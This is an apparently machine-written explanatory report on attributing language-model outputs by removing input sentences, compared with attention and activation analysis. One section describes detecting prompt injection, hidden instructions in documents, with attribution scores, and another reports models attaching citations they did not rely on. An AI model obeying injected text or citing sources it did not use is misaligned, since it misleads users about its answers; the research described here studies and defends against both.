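# Explaining a model's output by removing parts of its input, compared with attention and activation analysis

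## What are the three ways of explaining an output?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. When it answers a question about a document, the answer may depend on any part of the document, the wording of the question, or facts the model stored during training. Readers usually cannot tell which from the answer alone. Researchers have many methods for finding out. Some change the input and observe the output, while others examine the numbers the network computes in between.

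The simplest method is to remove part of the input, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. This method is based on the contribution view, which holds that an input explains an output to the extent that removing the input changes the output. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines influence this way, counting a set of words as influential if removing them would substantially change what the model generates. The other two methods examine attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that govern how much each position in the text draws on the others, and activations, which are the numbers the network computes at its internal layers. The three methods can point to different parts of the same input, partly because they examine different places in the network.

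### One answer, followed through the network

Suppose a user gives a language model this passage: "The Harrow bridge opened in 1932. A flood closed it in 1951. It reopened in 1954." The user then asks whether traffic could cross the bridge in 1953, yes or no. The model correctly answers "no".

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes as a series of additions. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds to it. A layer's activations include this running total.

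Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. At any position, a head compares that position's vector with its own and all earlier ones, and converts the resulting match scores into attention weights. These are non-negative and sum to one. The head also computes a value vector for each position, which is the content it would copy from there. Its output at position i is a weighted sum over the positions j up to and including i:

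output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) × value(j)

At the last position before the answer, one head might place a weight of 0.6 on "closed" and 0.1 on "reopened", and spread the rest over other tokens. These weights set the proportions in which the head mixes the value vectors, but its output also depends on the vectors themselves. A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads, each with its own weights, and these can differ from head to head. Between attention layers, feedforward blocks transform the vector at each position separately.

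After its last layer, the model compares the final vector at the last position, z, with a stored vector u for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a raw score, or logit, and the model converts the logits into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, only two of these probabilities matter, and they can be compared using the log-odds, which is the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other. If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.9 and "yes" 0.1, the log-odds in favour of "no" are about 2.2. A value of zero would mean the two answers are equally likely, and a negative value would mean "yes" is more likely.

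Log-odds have a second, less obvious advantage, which Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, set out. The log-probability of any token equals z · u minus a constant that depends on the whole vocabulary. An outsider who sees only the few likeliest tokens cannot recover that constant. Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels it:

log-odds = log P(no) − log P(yes) = z · (u_no − u_yes)

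Computing the left side requires only output probabilities, which some commercial services disclose and others withhold. The right side is an exact measurement of the last layer's activation along one direction. The same number therefore describes both the model's outward behaviour and its internals, so all three approaches can use it as a common measure.

### Three questions about the same "no"

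Analysts inspect attention weights to find out which positions the model read from. The model computes these weights during an ordinary run, one set per head, and analysts usually average or otherwise combine them into a single score for each word. A high score on "1951" means that many heads gave that position some weight, or a few gave it a lot.

In activation analysis, the analyst looks for what the model represented. An analyst might collect activations at one layer from many passages about bridges and roads, label each passage by whether the route was open on the date in question, and train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new passages, the information is present at that layer in a form a simple classifier can extract. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many directions that often match concepts people can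 recognize, let the analyst look without choosing a label first.

The contribution view concerns what the answer depended on. Delete the sentence about the flood, ask again, and suppose the probability of "no" falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The log-odds drop from 2.2 to about −0.8, so the sentence has a removal effect of roughly 3. Deleting the sentence about the 1932 opening might lower the log-odds by only 0.1. (The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is the real one.)

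None of these results implies the others. A probe could easily recover the opening year from the activations even if the model would still have answered "no" with the year removed from its input. Ferrando and colleagues similarly divide the whole field into methods that locate the inputs or components responsible for a prediction and methods that decode the information stored in a network. Removal belongs to the first group and probing to the second. Attention weights are harder to classify because people have often used them to locate causes, although they describe only one step of the computation.

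### Observation and intervention, inputs and internals

These methods differ in whether they look inside the model and in the kind of evidence they provide. The evidence is observational if it comes from undisturbed runs, and interventional if it comes from changing something and running the model again.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference between observing activations and changing them, using the example of a model that sometimes refuses a request. If the activations at some layer predict refusal accurately, that layer may be producing the refusals, or an earlier layer may have encoded something else that shapes both the later activations and the refusal. Observation alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. If a researcher overwrites the activations and the refusal rate changes, the layer has an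 effect on refusal, at least on the prompts tested.

What a method scores is a separate matter. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers use the same few techniques whether they score parts of the input, parts of the network or examples in the training data. Deleting a sentence and disabling an attention head are the same experiment carried out on different objects. Leaving training data aside, the two contrasts give four combinations:

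| | Inputs | Internal parts |
|---|---|---|
| **Observational** | Recording which prompts go with which answers | Attention maps, probes |
| **Interventional** | Input removal | Activation patching |

The method in the upper left cell is the least used for explanation. For example, an analyst might notice that the model outputs "no" more often when a passage mentions a flood. This is weak evidence that mentioning a flood causes the answer, because passages about floods differ from others in many ways.

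Activation patching, in the lower right, replaces an activation in one run with the activation saved from another. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) demonstrate it in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* on a transformer that classifies sounds. They ran the network on a recording of rain, but swapped in the output that its first feedforward block had produced for a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed. Cirillo and colleagues treat observing activations without changing them as a way to form hypotheses, and interventions like this one as the way to test them.

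The table also shows why comparing an attention map with a list of removal effects can mislead. The two differ both in what they examine (internal parts or inputs) and in how they examine it (observation or intervention). A disagreement between them therefore does not show that internal evidence is inferior, since patching also examines internal parts and tests causes directly.

Classifying prompt changes as interventions is open to dispute. Joshi and colleagues do so, but elsewhere in the same paper they call the evidence from LIME and SHAP, two well-known methods that score inputs by perturbing them, "associational throughout", because nobody has intervened on the process that generates the data. That is a fair warning against drawing conclusions about the world, since deleting the flood sentence teaches us nothing about floods or bridges. It has less force when the question is how the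 model responds, because the analyst sets the input and the model computes the result, which is a direct intervention. The result still shows only the effect of this edit on this prompt.

### Dividing the credit for one output

Removal gives a number for each sentence, which can naturally be read as that sentence's share of responsibility for the output. Researchers call this division of responsibility among the inputs credit assignment. *Do Explanations Explain?* (Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, 2022) describes it in terms of cooperative game theory, where several players earn a joint payoff that must be divided according to how much is due to each. The input features are the players and the network's output is the payoff. In the bridge case, the players are the three sentences and the payoff is the log-odds of "no".

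A player's contribution is always relative to what happens when the player is absent, so Khakzar and colleagues hold that importance is meaningful only relative to a reference state. That state might be a patch of noise in an image, or an empty space or neutral filler in a sentence.

"Credit assignment" has an older and more common meaning in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. If a chess program wins after sixty moves, for example, the problem is to work out which moves led to the win. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces this problem to Marvin Minsky's work of 1961 and describes it as learning to associate actions with distant future outcomes. Reinforcement learning assigns credit to the program's own actions over time to make it act better, whereas the methods in this report assign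 credit to pieces of text that are all present at once, to explain a model that stays unchanged. The survey also sets aside a third sense, structural credit assignment, which distributes credit or blame among a network's individual parameters.

The problems differ but share some tools. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, some recent training methods score each turn an AI agent takes by leaving that turn out. Others use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff. Both techniques can also score inputs.

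### Causing a statement and supporting it

Part of the input can cause a model to make a statement without supporting it. Suppose the model, asked for a short history of the bridge, writes that it reopened in 1951. No sentence in the passage supports this, so a search for supporting evidence finds nothing. But the model probably made the error by misreading the sentence about the flood, in which case deleting that sentence should make the error much less probable.

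Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) supplied the terms for this distinction in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. A corroborative source supports a statement by matching it word for word, paraphrasing it or implying it. This doesn't depend on the model, so the same sources would corroborate the sentence if a different model had written it. A contributive source is one that influenced a particular model in producing the statement. Worledge and colleagues define contribution for training data by comparing the model with one trained without the source. In an appendix, they suggest extending the definition to prompts by asking what the output would have been without the source.

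Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) adopt that second version in *ContextCite*, a method that scores the sentences of a prompt by removing them in random combinations. They illustrate its value with a misread fact, where a reader who can find the misread sentence can correct the error. They add that when a model answers from what it learned in training, a contributive method should attribute the statement to no part of the prompt.

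Conversely, a source can support a statement without having caused the model to make it, which is a practical problem for systems that retrieve documents and cite them. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on the document. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. They call this failure post-rationalization, in which the model produces an answer and then attaches a document that fits.

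In an example from Khan and Bhuyan's *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into another document in the prompt, the plot summary of a Batman television episode, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode instead. Citations moved in this way for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, for 9.1% on a third, and for 2.9% on a set drawn from the wider web. The test shows that citations can depend on surface wording. It does not establish where the answer came from, because the Ledger article was in the prompt both times.

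In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether models take claims from retrieved passages or from memory. They replaced a fact, typically a date, with a false one in every retrieved passage. A model that still gives the original date must have taken it from memory. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims the researchers could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, at least 89% of those claims still carried a citation. The share from memory depends on how implausible the false date is. For the largest model, it was 8.5% when the date moved by two to five years and 17.6% when it moved by more than a century. Software that checks whether the passages support a claim did no better than chance at identifying the claims from memory.

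Removal did only a little better. Abbas and colleagues tested how well leave-one-out, which removes one passage at a time, could distinguish claims that came from the model's memory from claims that came from the passages. It scored between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is probably partly because a model may already know a fact that it also reads in a passage. It can then give the same answer without the passage, so removing the passage has little effect even if the model did use it.

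## How is an input scored by removing it?

The most direct removal score is leave-one-out, in which the analyst removes one part of the input at a time and keeps all the others. Each part that gets a score is a source, which can be a word, a sentence or a whole document. For a source s in a context C, the removal effect is

effect(s) = score(C) − score(C without s)

where the score is any single number that describes the output. For the question about the Harrow bridge, the score is the log-odds of "no". Four runs of the model, one on the full passage and one with each sentence missing, might give these invented results:

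| Sentence removed | Probability of "no" | Log-odds | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 2.20 | |
| "The Harrow bridge opened in 1932." | 0.89 | 2.09 | 0.11 |
| "A flood closed it in 1951." | 0.30 | −0.85 | 3.04 |
| "It reopened in 1954." | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.81 |

The answer depends mostly on the flood sentence, somewhat on the reopening and hardly at all on the opening. Scores can also be negative. If the user had asked about 1955, the right answer would be "yes", and deleting the flood sentence would probably make "yes" more likely, so that sentence would score below zero.

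Subtracting plain probabilities would rank the sentences in the same order here, but it understates changes near certainty. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 and a fall from 0.55 to 0.46 are both 0.09 in probability, but in log-odds the first is 2.4 and the second is 0.36. The larger figure for the first is reasonable because the chance of the other answer has grown tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.10.

Because most answers are longer than one word, *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses the log-probability of the whole response as the score. The analyst gives the model the shortened context followed by the original response, then adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to the response's tokens, so the model doesn't write a new answer each time. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) applies leave-one-out to the steps an AI agent took before a given action, and divides the sum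 by the number of tokens in the response. This makes scores comparable across responses of different lengths without changing the ranking of sources for any one response.

Holding the response fixed can hide the influence of the context when the analyst wants to explain only one sentence of the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age comes from the birth year in the context. But if the analyst scores only the second sentence, removing the birth year from the context may have no effect, because the first sentence of the response still contains it.

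Scores can also be misread. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) turns leave-one-out effects into shares by setting negative ones to zero and dividing the rest by their sum. It labels a source with less than an equal share as something the model mainly knew already, but a small share shows only that other sources mattered more. In the bridge example, the shares are 3%, 77% and 20%, and an equal share would be 33%. The rule would thus label the reopening in 1954 as prior knowledge, although no model could know about an invented bridge.

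### Three choices behind every removal method

Leave-one-out is one of many methods that score inputs by removing them. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found 26 published methods of this kind and showed that three choices define each one: how to remove a feature (their word for a source), which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the results, either as one score per feature or as a short list of important features. They trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where something is present with an otherwise identical case where it is absent.

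Four older methods show how the choices combine:

| Method | How it removes a feature | Behaviour measured | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | Substitutes values from other examples | Error over a whole dataset | One feature at a time |
| Occlusion | Sets it to zero | One prediction | One feature at a time |
| LIME | Substitutes a default or random value | One prediction | Weights of a linear model |
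| SHAP | Averages over possible values | One prediction | Shapley values |

Leo Breiman's 2001 permutation tests measure how much a model relies on a feature in general. If shuffling the ages of all patients makes a medical model much less accurate, the model relies on age. Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced for image classifiers in 2014, blanks out one patch of an image at a time to see which patches a single prediction depends on. LIME followed in 2016 and SHAP in 2017. SHAP uses Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features.

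Leave-one-out on a language model is essentially occlusion, except that the analyst deletes part of the input instead of replacing it with zeros. Most older models need a value for every feature, so their users have to replace a removed feature with some other value. A language model accepts text of any length, so the analyst can delete a sentence, although this can change the meaning of the remaining text.

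The three choices are independent of one another. Covert and colleagues mixed them to create more than 60 new methods, and two explanations that disagree may differ in only one of the three. The choice of behaviour alone can matter a good deal. In their study of claims that come from memory, Abbas and colleagues also removed all the retrieved passages at once and measured the change in two ways. The change at the disputed date separated memory from context with an average score of 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing, while the change over the whole sentence scored 0.67. This difference is plausible, since most words in a sentence are easy to predict from the words around them, and their probabilities add noise.

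### From LIME to ContextCite

Removing one source at a time shows what happens when a single source is missing and all the others are present. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed for classifiers of any kind, instead removes many features at once, in random groups, and fits a simple model to the results. This surrogate model has one weight per feature. If u(S) is the classifier's output when only the features in the set S are present, LIME chooses weights b to minimise

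Σ π(S) × (b₀ + Σ bᵢ − u(S))² + penalty(b)

The outer sum runs over the sampled sets and the inner sum over the features present in S. The squared term is the surrogate's prediction error. The factor π(S) gives more influence to sets close to the complete input, so the surrogate is most accurate when few features are missing. The penalty keeps most weights at or near zero, which makes the explanation short.

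ContextCite applies the same idea to generated text. It works as follows:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Flip a fair coin for each source and delete the ones that come up tails.
3. Give the model the shortened context and the question, and compute the probability p of its original response.
4. Convert p into its logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which is the log-odds of the original response against every other response. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, whereas logits have no limits, so a linear model can predict them more naturally.
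5. Repeat this for n random subsets, and fit a linear model that predicts the logit from the list of sources present.
6. Read the weight of each source as its score.

Unlike LIME, ContextCite weights every subset equally when fitting its surrogate, however many sentences the subset leaves out. The surrogate therefore describes the model's behaviour across shortened contexts of all lengths.

The bridge passage is short enough to try every subset. The table above covers the four subsets with two or three sentences. Suppose the log-odds of "no" are 1.27 with only the flood sentence, −0.41 with only the reopening, −1.99 with only the opening, and −0.49 with no passage at all. An unpenalized linear fit to all eight subsets gives each sentence a weight equal to the average log-odds when it is present minus the average when it is absent. The weights are 2.67 for the flood sentence and 0.72 for the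 reopening, close to their leave-one-out effects of 3.04 and 0.81.

The opening sentence gets −0.43, although its leave-one-out effect was slightly positive. The average includes cases where the flood sentence is missing, and in those cases the information that the bridge opened in 1932 makes "yes" more likely. Both numbers are correct, but only the leave-one-out effect describes the prompt the model received, in which the flood sentence is present.

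With longer contexts, trying every subset is impossible. For example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B, an open model, a context of 98 sentences and asked it about the weather in Antarctica, using only 32 random subsets. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 results, because infinitely many sets of weights would fit perfectly. ContextCite instead uses the lasso, a form of regression with a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. This works if only a few sentences matter.

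In this case, two sentences affected the output. The subsets fell into four clusters, according to which of the two were present. Removing both had about the same effect as the sum of removing each alone, so a linear model described the behaviour well. In a summarisation dataset and a question-answering dataset, usually only a handful of sentences at least doubled or halved the probability of a statement when removed. In theory, the number of subsets required grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources.

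The method is less reliable when these conditions fail. If several sentences contain the same fact, the response changes only when all of them are removed, and no sum of separate weights can reproduce that. Single words are also harder to score than sentences, because a statement may depend on many words and the words depend on each other. Users can check for these problems by setting aside a few subsets and testing whether the weights predict the results for them.

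### Testing whether the scores are right

If a score is supposed to show the effect of removing a source, researchers can test it by removing sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do this with two measures.

The top-k log-probability drop tests whether a method has found the most important sources. The researcher removes the k sources with the highest scores, all at once, and calculates

drop = log P(response | full context) − log P(response | context without the top k)

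A larger drop means that the method found sources on which the response depended more heavily.

The linear datamodeling score tests all the sources' scores together. The researcher draws random subsets of the context and predicts the result for each by adding up the scores of the sources it contains. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities of the response. It is 1 if the sources' scores put every subset in the right order and around 0 if they are uninformative. On the eight subsets of the bridge passage, the correlation is 0.88 for the leave-one-out effects and 0.93 for the averaged weights.

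Each measure favors a particular method. No method can beat leave-one-out on the top-k drop when k is 1, because leave-one-out removes each source in turn and picks the one whose removal causes the largest drop. The linear datamodeling score favors ContextCite, which learns its weights from the same kind of random subsets that the test uses. A good result on one measure is therefore weaker evidence than a good result on both.

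Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with other methods on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a single Wikipedia article, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. The other methods were leave-one-out, attention weights averaged over all heads and layers, similarity in meaning between a source and the statement, and gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if the vectors representing a source changed very slightly. With 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat all of them on both measures. Leave-one-out needed about five times as many runs on the first dataset, where articles average 166 sentences.

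The averaged attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, another small model. An analyst who had tested attention only on Llama might have concluded that it could replace removal and require less computation.

### Three uses for the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried ContextCite on three practical problems, including checking answers. They had Llama-3-8B answer 1,000 questions from each of two datasets and used 256 subsets per answer to find the highest-scoring sentences. They then showed the same model only those sentences and asked whether the answer followed from them. The model's confidence in "yes" distinguished right answers from wrong ones substantially better than when it checked against the full context.

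They also used the scores to shorten the context and ask the question again. Keeping only the top 2 to 16 sentences improved the average quality of the answers on one dataset, and keeping the top 8 to 128 did so on the other. Their explanation is that models sometimes find the right sentences but misread them amid irrelevant text, and pruning can help with that. But the highest-scoring sentences are the ones behind the original answer, so pruning doesn't help if the model relied on the wrong sentences to begin with.

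The third use was detecting prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a document that a model will read. If the attack works, the hidden text has changed the response and should get a high score. The results varied with the type of attack:

| Attack | Successful attacks tested | Injected text ranked first | Ranked in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand, on Phi-3-mini | 20 | 90% | 100% |
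| Optimised by computer, on Phi-3-mini | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Optimised by computer, on Llama-3-8B | 91 | 98.8% | 100% |

According to the main text, ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time. That figure is roughly right for the three sets pooled, where the Llama cases dominate, but too high for either set of attacks on Phi-3-mini. In one apparent miss, the attack was meant to make the model refuse to summarise an article about a town, and ContextCite ranked a sentence about a protester's self-immolation above the injected text. The model refused even without the injection, so the ranking was probably right.

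### What the scores cost

Most of the compute in removal goes to running the model again, with one forward pass through the network per run. Leave-one-out needs one pass for each source plus one for the original input, which makes 99 passes for the 98 sentences about Antarctica. ContextCite used 32 ablations, which it can run in parallel and reuse to explain other statements in the same response. Exact Shapley values would require a pass for every subset of the sentences, or about 3 × 10²⁹ passes, so researchers estimate them from samples.

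ContextCite takes less time than its number of passes suggests, because a typical subset leaves out half the text. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) timed leave-one-out and ContextCite on documents averaging about 37 parts, and compared them with a probe that predicts leave-one-out scores from attention weights in a single pass. Leave-one-out took 33 to 36 times as long as the probe, close to the number of parts. ContextCite with 128 subsets took 68 to 88 times as long as the probe, well below 128.

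Liu and colleagues set out to make leave-one-out affordable on large models. Their system, AttriBoT, combines four techniques:

- **Caching.** A language model processes text from left to right, so its calculations for the text before a deleted sentence are the same as in the original run. AttriBoT stores and reuses them. This halves the work in theory and made it about 1.6 times faster in practice, with almost no change to the scores.
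- **Scoring in stages.** With ten paragraphs, AttriBoT first removes each paragraph as a whole, keeps the two with the largest effects, and scores only the sentences in those two.
- **A smaller model.** AttriBoT takes the response that the large model wrote and measures how removals change its probability under a smaller model of the same family.
- **Pruning.** The smaller model eliminates the sources that appear unimportant, and the large model scores the rest.

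Liu and colleagues tested the assumptions behind these shortcuts on a model with 70 billion parameters. The effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences. Scores from a model with 8 billion parameters correlated at 0.94 with those from the large model, and scores from a model with 1 billion correlated at 0.88. By combining techniques, AttriBoT ran up to 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out and still identified the most important sources better than attention, gradients or text similarity did.

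AttriBoT also recovered those sources as well as ContextCite with a small fraction of the compute. However, the test measured success by agreement with leave-one-out scores, which AttriBoT is designed to approximate and ContextCite is not. Using a smaller model also weakens the causal claim, because the scores come from real interventions on that model and are only predictions about the model that wrote the response.

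*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) replaces the choice between keeping and deleting a source with a setting from 0 to 1 that gradually reduces the model's attention to it. Near the full prompt, a polynomial in these settings can approximate the model's output. One gradient calculation gives the linear term for every source, and changing many settings together in random directions provides estimates of the higher terms. If those terms shrink quickly enough, a condition Liaw and colleagues call stability, the number of model calls depends only on the error ε that the user will accept, not on the prompt's length, and grows in proportion to √log(1/ε) / ε. They also proved that no method with the same kind of access can improve on that rate.

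Their experiment was small, with 12 short passages and a model of 1 billion parameters. The higher terms shrank as the theory requires, but the authors acknowledge that ordinary leave-one-out might be faster at this size. Each call also takes more computation than a normal forward pass because it has to calculate derivatives. It is not yet known whether larger models and longer prompts meet the stability condition.

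### Models that reveal only their outputs

Leave-one-out and ContextCite do not need access to a network's weights or activations, so an outsider can apply them to a commercial model that keeps these secret, provided the service returns the probabilities of its outputs. Covert and colleagues point out that removal can explain any function that still produces an output when some inputs are missing.

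If the service returns only text, the outsider can estimate probabilities by asking the same question many times. If the model answers "no" in 90 of 100 attempts, the estimate is 0.9, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03. Removing the flood sentence lowers the probability to 0.3, which is easy to detect at that precision. Removing the opening sentence lowers it only to 0.89, and the outsider would need about 7,500 attempts with each version of the passage to make that difference twice its standard error. Sampling is therefore a practical way to find the few sources that matter most, but ranking the many that matter slightly would take too many attempts.

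Long responses are also hard to compare, because a model will almost never write the same paragraph twice. The outsider has to measure something simpler, such as whether the new response contains the same date, as Abbas and colleagues did in their test with false dates.

Only some of the shortcuts work on closed models. Scoring in stages does, because it only requires deleting text, starting with larger pieces. Caching requires control over how the model runs, although a provider could offer it, and the method of Liaw and colleagues requires gradients. An open model could stand in for a closed one, but Liu and colleagues found high correlations between models of the same family, and a closed model's family may include no open models.

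## Does it matter how the input is removed?

So far, the analyst has removed sentences from the bridge passage by deleting them. Other ways of removing part of an input can give different scores, because each compares the original run with a different alternative. For most of these methods, Covert and colleagues require that the output after the removal not depend on what the removed part contained. Some published methods fail this basic requirement. For example, blurring part of a photograph erases fine detail but leaves a large object such as a mountain visible.

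The main operations that meet the requirement are:

| Operation | What happens to "A flood closed it in 1951." | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The text closes up around the gap | What would the output be if the user had left the sentence out? |
| Placeholder | A marker such as "[removed]" takes its place | What would the output be if the text showed that something was missing? |
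| Setting to zero | The vectors for its tokens become zeros | What would the output be if these positions held only zeros? |
| Independent sampling | Random sentences from other passages take its place | What is the average output if this sentence varies freely and the rest stays the same? |
| Conditional sampling | Sentences that fit the rest of the passage take its place | What is the average output given only what the rest implies? |
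| Blocking attention | It stays in place, but no later token can read from it | What would the output be if the model could not use the sentence but the layout stayed the same? |

These operations also have side effects. Deleting the opening sentence leaves "A flood closed it in 1951" without a bridge for "it" to refer to, so the score combines the loss of the year with the loss of the name. A placeholder is new text, and the model may respond to it. Zero doesn't always indicate missing data, since in some data it is a real value, such as an alarming blood pressure reading. Blocking attention to the removed text has to cover every later token at every layer, or another token can copy the information and pass it to the answer. Blocking also increases the remaining attention weights, since they must still sum to one.

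### Two sensors that always agree

Independent and conditional sampling can disagree even about a very simple program. Suppose a bridge has a north sensor, x₁, and a south sensor, x₂. Each gives 1 when the bridge is open and −1 when it is closed. The bridge is open half the time, so both sensors average 0, and they always agree. A program reports the state of the bridge by copying the north sensor:

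f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

Today both sensors give 1, so the output is 1, which is 1 above its average. To assign each sensor a share of this difference, the analyst needs the average output when only some of today's readings are available. Independent sampling draws each missing reading from all days, while conditional sampling draws it only from days that match the available readings.

| Available readings | Independent sampling | Conditional sampling |
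|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| North only | 1 | 1 |
| South only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only when the south reading is available and the north reading is missing. Independent sampling then draws north readings of 1 and −1 equally often. Conditional sampling uses only days when the south sensor gave 1, and on those days the north sensor gave 1 too.

An input's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across all orders of adding the inputs. Under independent sampling, the north sensor adds 1 in both orders and the south sensor adds 0, so their values are 1 and 0. Under conditional sampling, whichever sensor comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets one half. Leave-one-out also gives 1 and 0 under independent sampling, but it gives both sensors 0 under conditional sampling, because either reading reveals the other.

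### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used a version of this example to argue that conditional sampling is the wrong choice. They point out that a program's inputs cause its output, however the things those inputs represent are related in the world. To measure an input's effect, the analyst should therefore set that input and let the others vary as they usually do, which breaks its correlation with them. In the example, changing x₂ never changes f, so x₂ should get no credit.

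*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) reports the same problem in a model that predicts the progress of diabetes. The model ignored seven of its ten input features, yet conditional sampling gave credit to those seven. This could mislead someone checking a model for discrimination, because a characteristic that the model ignores could appear to influence its decisions.

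The case for conditional sampling is that real inputs are correlated. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, argues that independent sampling runs the model on implausible combinations absent from its training data, where its output has little practical relevance. In the bridge example, independent sampling includes cases where one sensor reads 1 and the other reads −1, which never happens.

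However, avoiding unrealistic inputs can hide differences between programs. A program that copied the south sensor, or averaged the two, would give the same output as f on every real day. Conditional sampling gives all three programs the same scores, one half for each sensor. Independent sampling can distinguish them, but only because it tries combinations of readings that never occur. An engineer needs those combinations to find out what would happen if the north sensor broke.

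The 2017 SHAP paper contained both approaches. It defined Shapley values with conditional averages, but approximated them by independent sampling because conditional averages are hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation correct and the definition mistaken. The choice matters because, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the two kinds of score coincide only when features are independent.

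In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice of removal method depends on the explanation's purpose. An explanation for a rejected loan applicant should be true to the model, because the applicant wants to know what would change the lender's decision. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and set each applicant's highest-scoring features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when the scores came from independent sampling.

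Chen and colleagues prefer scores that are true to the data when a biologist is looking for genes that affect a drug response. They simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tended to use only one gene from each correlated group. Conditional sampling found more of the 40 because it also assigned importance to genes that the model didn't use but that were correlated with ones it did.

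Each experiment favors the method that suits its purpose. The loan test changes features separately, as independent sampling does, and the gene test measures success by facts outside the model. The experiments therefore support Chen and colleagues' view that the methods answer different questions, but they do not show that either method is better in general. Chen and colleagues usually prefer independent sampling for explaining a model's output, but conditional scores can reveal that a model depends indirectly on a characteristic its designers excluded, such as body mass index in a model that uses waist size.

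*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, that the answer depends on why the inputs are correlated. Its scores equal those from independent sampling if the inputs have a common cause, as the two sensors do, and those from conditional sampling if the inputs influence each other in both directions.

### Replacing a word with one that fits

Conditional sampling requires the probability of each possible replacement given the rest of the input. For tables of data, analysts usually have to estimate this separately, but a language model already assigns probabilities to text. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use the model's own probabilities to remove one token of a prompt:

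score = log P(response | prompt) − log Σ P(w | rest of prompt) × P(response | prompt with w)

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. A language model normally predicts a token only from the text before it, so the method uses Bayes' rule to include the text after it as well. A replacement gets a high weight if it is likely after the earlier words and makes the later words likely.

If the analyst removes "1951" from the bridge passage, conditional sampling will probably replace it with a year shortly before 1954, when the bridge reopened. With 1950 or 1952 the answer would still be "no", so "1951" would get a score near zero. A low conditional score therefore means that the exact word added little to what the other words implied, but the model may still have used it. Independent sampling might instead insert 1987, and the bridge would then reopen before it closed.

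Shilpika and colleagues found this pattern in tests with seven prompts and eight models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. In the newer models, most tokens with scores near zero were easy to guess from the rest of the prompt. Some scores were negative, meaning that likely replacements would have made the response more probable. One prompt contained a text labelled "Passage" and a question about when the Cassini space probe was launched. Part of the word "Passage" scored below zero, and the model's response was muddled. When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the model gave a clear answer.

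### When the edited input is strange

Placeholders, zeros and independent sampling can all produce inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. The output may then change because the input is strange rather than because useful information is gone. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, using the popular image classifier ResNet-50. When they blacked out square patches of photographs, the classifier's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of a photograph was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to what it showed.

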